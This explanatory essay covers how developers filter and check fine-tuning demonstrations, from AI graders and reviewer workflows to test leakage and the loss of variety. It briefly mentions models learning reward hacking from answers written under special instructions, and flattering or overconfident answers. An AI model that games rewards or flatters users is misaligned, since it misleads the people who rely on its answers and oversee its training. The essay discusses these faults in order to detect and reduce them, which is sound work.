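*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese model whose developers had a language model rate 500,000 exchanges, then trained a smaller model to predict quality scores from 1 to 5. They trained a second version to give a reason with its score, which makes the score easier for a person to question. Both filters closely resemble a reward model, and both learn the rating model's biases along with its knowledge.

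The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes rules that remove overused phrases and clichés, and thresholds that vary by source. Some open datasets lost many examples, while curated ones lost few. LFM2's developers also added the preferred answers from preference pairs to the SFT data, to bring the model closer to what later preference training would favour. This may make preference training easier, but any fault the preferences reward then also appears in the demonstrations.

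Three reports from 2026 measure the effect of filtering demonstrations. *ZGCM-1* (2026) combines fixed rules with an AI grader that its developers calibrated against human labels. The grader scores qualities such as educational value and logical soundness. Discarding about half of the candidate examples gave better results overall than keeping them all, though not on every benchmark.

In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the developers chose examples to target the model's weaknesses. The model answered a set of held-out questions, and an AI judge compared its answers with reference answers. For each failure, the judge described the missing skill and the training data that might supply it. The developers used these descriptions to select 512,000 examples from a larger pool. The model's average score over eleven benchmarks was 74.4, which was 1.5 points higher than with another selection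 of the same size from the same pool. One of the largest gains was 3.6 points on AIME25, a 30-problem mathematics competition, or about one more problem solved.

*CuratorKIT* (2026) compares filtered and unfiltered data written by models of three sizes. The scores below are for a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on each set. They use a form of ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference text.

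| Size of the model that wrote the data | Unfiltered | Filtered | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.523 | 0.539 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 0.558 | 0.561 | 0.5% |
| 8 billion | 0.573 | 0.576 | 0.5% |

Using a better writer helped more than filtering a weak writer's output. But overlap with a reference is a crude measure of quality. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised summaries for ROUGE, which measures such overlap, quality peaked early. These gains in benchmark scores and overlap also do not show whether filtering reduced flattery, padding or unwarranted confidence, so a developer worried about those faults needs more specific checks.

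### One answer through five checks

Suppose a user asks how to remove duplicates from a Python list without changing the order. A model writes a demonstration that begins "Great question!" and says that `list(set(items))` will definitely keep the original order.

Before judging the answer, the developer records which model wrote it, under what system prompt, which scores it received and who edited it. In this case, the system prompt asked for an enthusiastic and confident tone. If the developer trains on the answer without that prompt, the tone may become the assistant's default. Similarly, training on answers written under special instructions increased hacking even after researchers had removed every hack. The case is realistic, since Meta used system prompts to steer the tone of some of Llama 3's answers. Records also help when developers discover a fault late. *A Sovereign, Indic-First,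 Reasoning Model* (2026) lists which training runs led to the released model and which did not. Its developers discarded one run because of an error in splitting the data, then rebuilt the training set and continued from there.

Next, the reviewer checks for truth by listing the claims that could be false, looking each one up in a source other than the model that wrote it, and running the code on several inputs. For the list 1, 2, 2, 3, the code correctly returns 1, 2, 3. For 3, 1, 3, 2 it also returns 1, 2, 3, when the right answer is 3, 1, 2. The first test passed only because that list was already sorted. The reviewer replaces the code with `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`, which keeps the original order. This check catches confidently stated errors of the kind that Hosking and colleagues' raters missed, if the reviewer has the time and knowledge to do it properly.

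A second reviewer then checks the corrected answer without seeing the first reviewer's verdict, the writer's name or the reward score, since any of these could discourage an objection. This reviewer notices that the new code fails if the items are themselves lists, and adds a sentence saying so. If the two reviewers disagree about whether an answer is acceptable, the developer can ask a specialist to decide.

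The benefit of a second reviewer depends on the two reviewers making different mistakes. Suppose each misses 30 of 100 errors. If their misses are independent, only 9 errors get past both. But if 20 of the errors are so plausible that every reviewer misses them, and each reviewer misses 10 of the other 80 at random, about 21 get past both. A second reviewer is good at catching careless mistakes but much worse at catching persuasive falsehoods, so a second review can't replace looking things up.

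Both reviewers may leave "Great question!" in a demonstration, since one friendly opening does no harm. Overuse of such openings is visible only across the whole set. To detect it, the developer compares the length, tone and word frequencies of the demonstrations with those of reference answers to similar requests. The developer might find, for example, that 12% of the demonstrations open with praise, compared with 1% of the reference answers, and can then remove the praise from most of those demonstrations.

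Unlike OpenAI's search for "goblin", comparing how often every word appears in the demonstrations and the reference answers does not require anyone to suspect a particular word first, but it does produce false alarms. If a word appears in 30 of 10,000 demonstrations and 10 of 10,000 reference answers, a difference that large would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time. Among 20,000 words, that could still mean around 30 false alarms, so someone has to read examples of the words with the largest differences. The reference answers also need to come from a different source, because if the same model wrote both sets, they would share its habits and the comparison would not reveal them.

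Finally, the developer trains one model with the new batch of demonstrations and another without it, and tests both on measures that don't come from raters. For this batch, these could be programming problems with hidden tests, factual questions with known answers, and questions in which the user states a false belief. The comparison can reveal faults that no reviewer saw in the text, including traits passed on by subliminal learning if the tests happen to cover them. Small differences may be due to chance, since two equally good models that each answer about 70% of 1,000 questions correctly will often differ by 2 points.

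Tests lose their value if developers tune to them or if the answers leak into the training data. *Tulu 3* (2024) therefore uses one set of evaluations during development and a separate, unseen set afterwards to assess the developers' decisions. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a search for leaked test questions in its midtraining data, which a model sees between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning. Its developers removed over 60,000 examples related to a single reading test. Leaks inflated some scores but not others, and on one set of mathematics problems the model did better without the leaked questions. The developers also found that a change of format can look like a loss of ability. A model's score on those mathematics problems fell from 49 to 0 after it was trained on text with special chat markers, mostly because the scoring program could not read answers in which the model had printed the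 markers.

### Filters that share the raters' errors

Filtering demonstrations by human ratings can make persuasive falsehoods more common, and so can filtering with a reward model or AI judge that favours the same kinds of answers as the raters. Checking whether an answer is true can help because the result doesn't depend on how convincing the answer sounds, but this works only for claims that someone can verify.

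Demonstrations credited to people may also contain machine preferences, because a paid writer can save time by pasting in a chatbot's answer. A quality review might not expose this, since Meta found in a comparison of 180 answers that the model's were often as good as the people's. Even an accurate pasted answer can introduce another model's habits, as well as facts the new model hasn't learned, and the record will wrongly attribute it to a person.

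Comparing a writer's answers with chatbot answers to the same prompts may reveal heavy copying, but it could also flag people who naturally write in a similar style. A developer could instead let writers use models and record when they do. When annotators improved the preferred answers in Llama 3's comparison data, Meta let them either edit the text themselves or prompt the model to revise it. Recording which method annotators used would be more useful than imposing an unenforceable ban.

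### The cost to variety

Strict curation can remove good but unusual answers, and reviewers who must match a company's preferences may come to approve only one style. LIMA's demonstrations were deliberately uniform in tone, which improved the model in preliminary experiments. A uniform tone may suit an assistant's manner better than stories or jokes.

Zhou and colleagues kept the style uniform while varying the questions, which avoids part of the problem. Llama 3's developers grouped similar dialogues, ranked the dialogues in each group by quality multiplied by difficulty, and kept a dialogue only if it differed enough from those already chosen. This removes near-copies but doesn't restore what an earlier filter discarded. A developer can look for such losses by comparing rejection rates across topics, languages and difficulty levels, and by reading a random sample of rejected answers. If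 good answers are being lost, developers can revise them instead, as Meta did for hard programming prompts. Revising is slower than deleting but preserves the range of examples.

### Training without demonstrations

In January 2025 DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason without supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. The rewards came from rules that checked the final answer or ran the code, and required the model to separate its reasoning from its answer. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. For problems like these, a developer may not need to collect and vet worked solutions. Skipping SFT can also preserve variety, as it did in the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues studied.

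But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, because a reward for correct answers doesn't penalise either fault. For its main model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on thousands of readable worked solutions and used many more demonstrations later in training. R1-Zero's results weaken the case for using demonstrations to teach mathematical skill, but not for using them to teach style. They also offer little evidence about requests such as comforting a bereaved user or giving feedback on a poem, where no program can check the answer and developers need demonstrations or ratings to define a good one.

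A model can learn to imitate demonstrations even if its developer leaves out the SFT stage. The Olmo 3 team included instruction data and written reasoning in midtraining, which raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 in a test that held the total amount of data constant. A developer who starts reinforcement learning from a base model like that has skipped the usual point for checking demonstrations, so the checks would have to cover the midtraining data as well.
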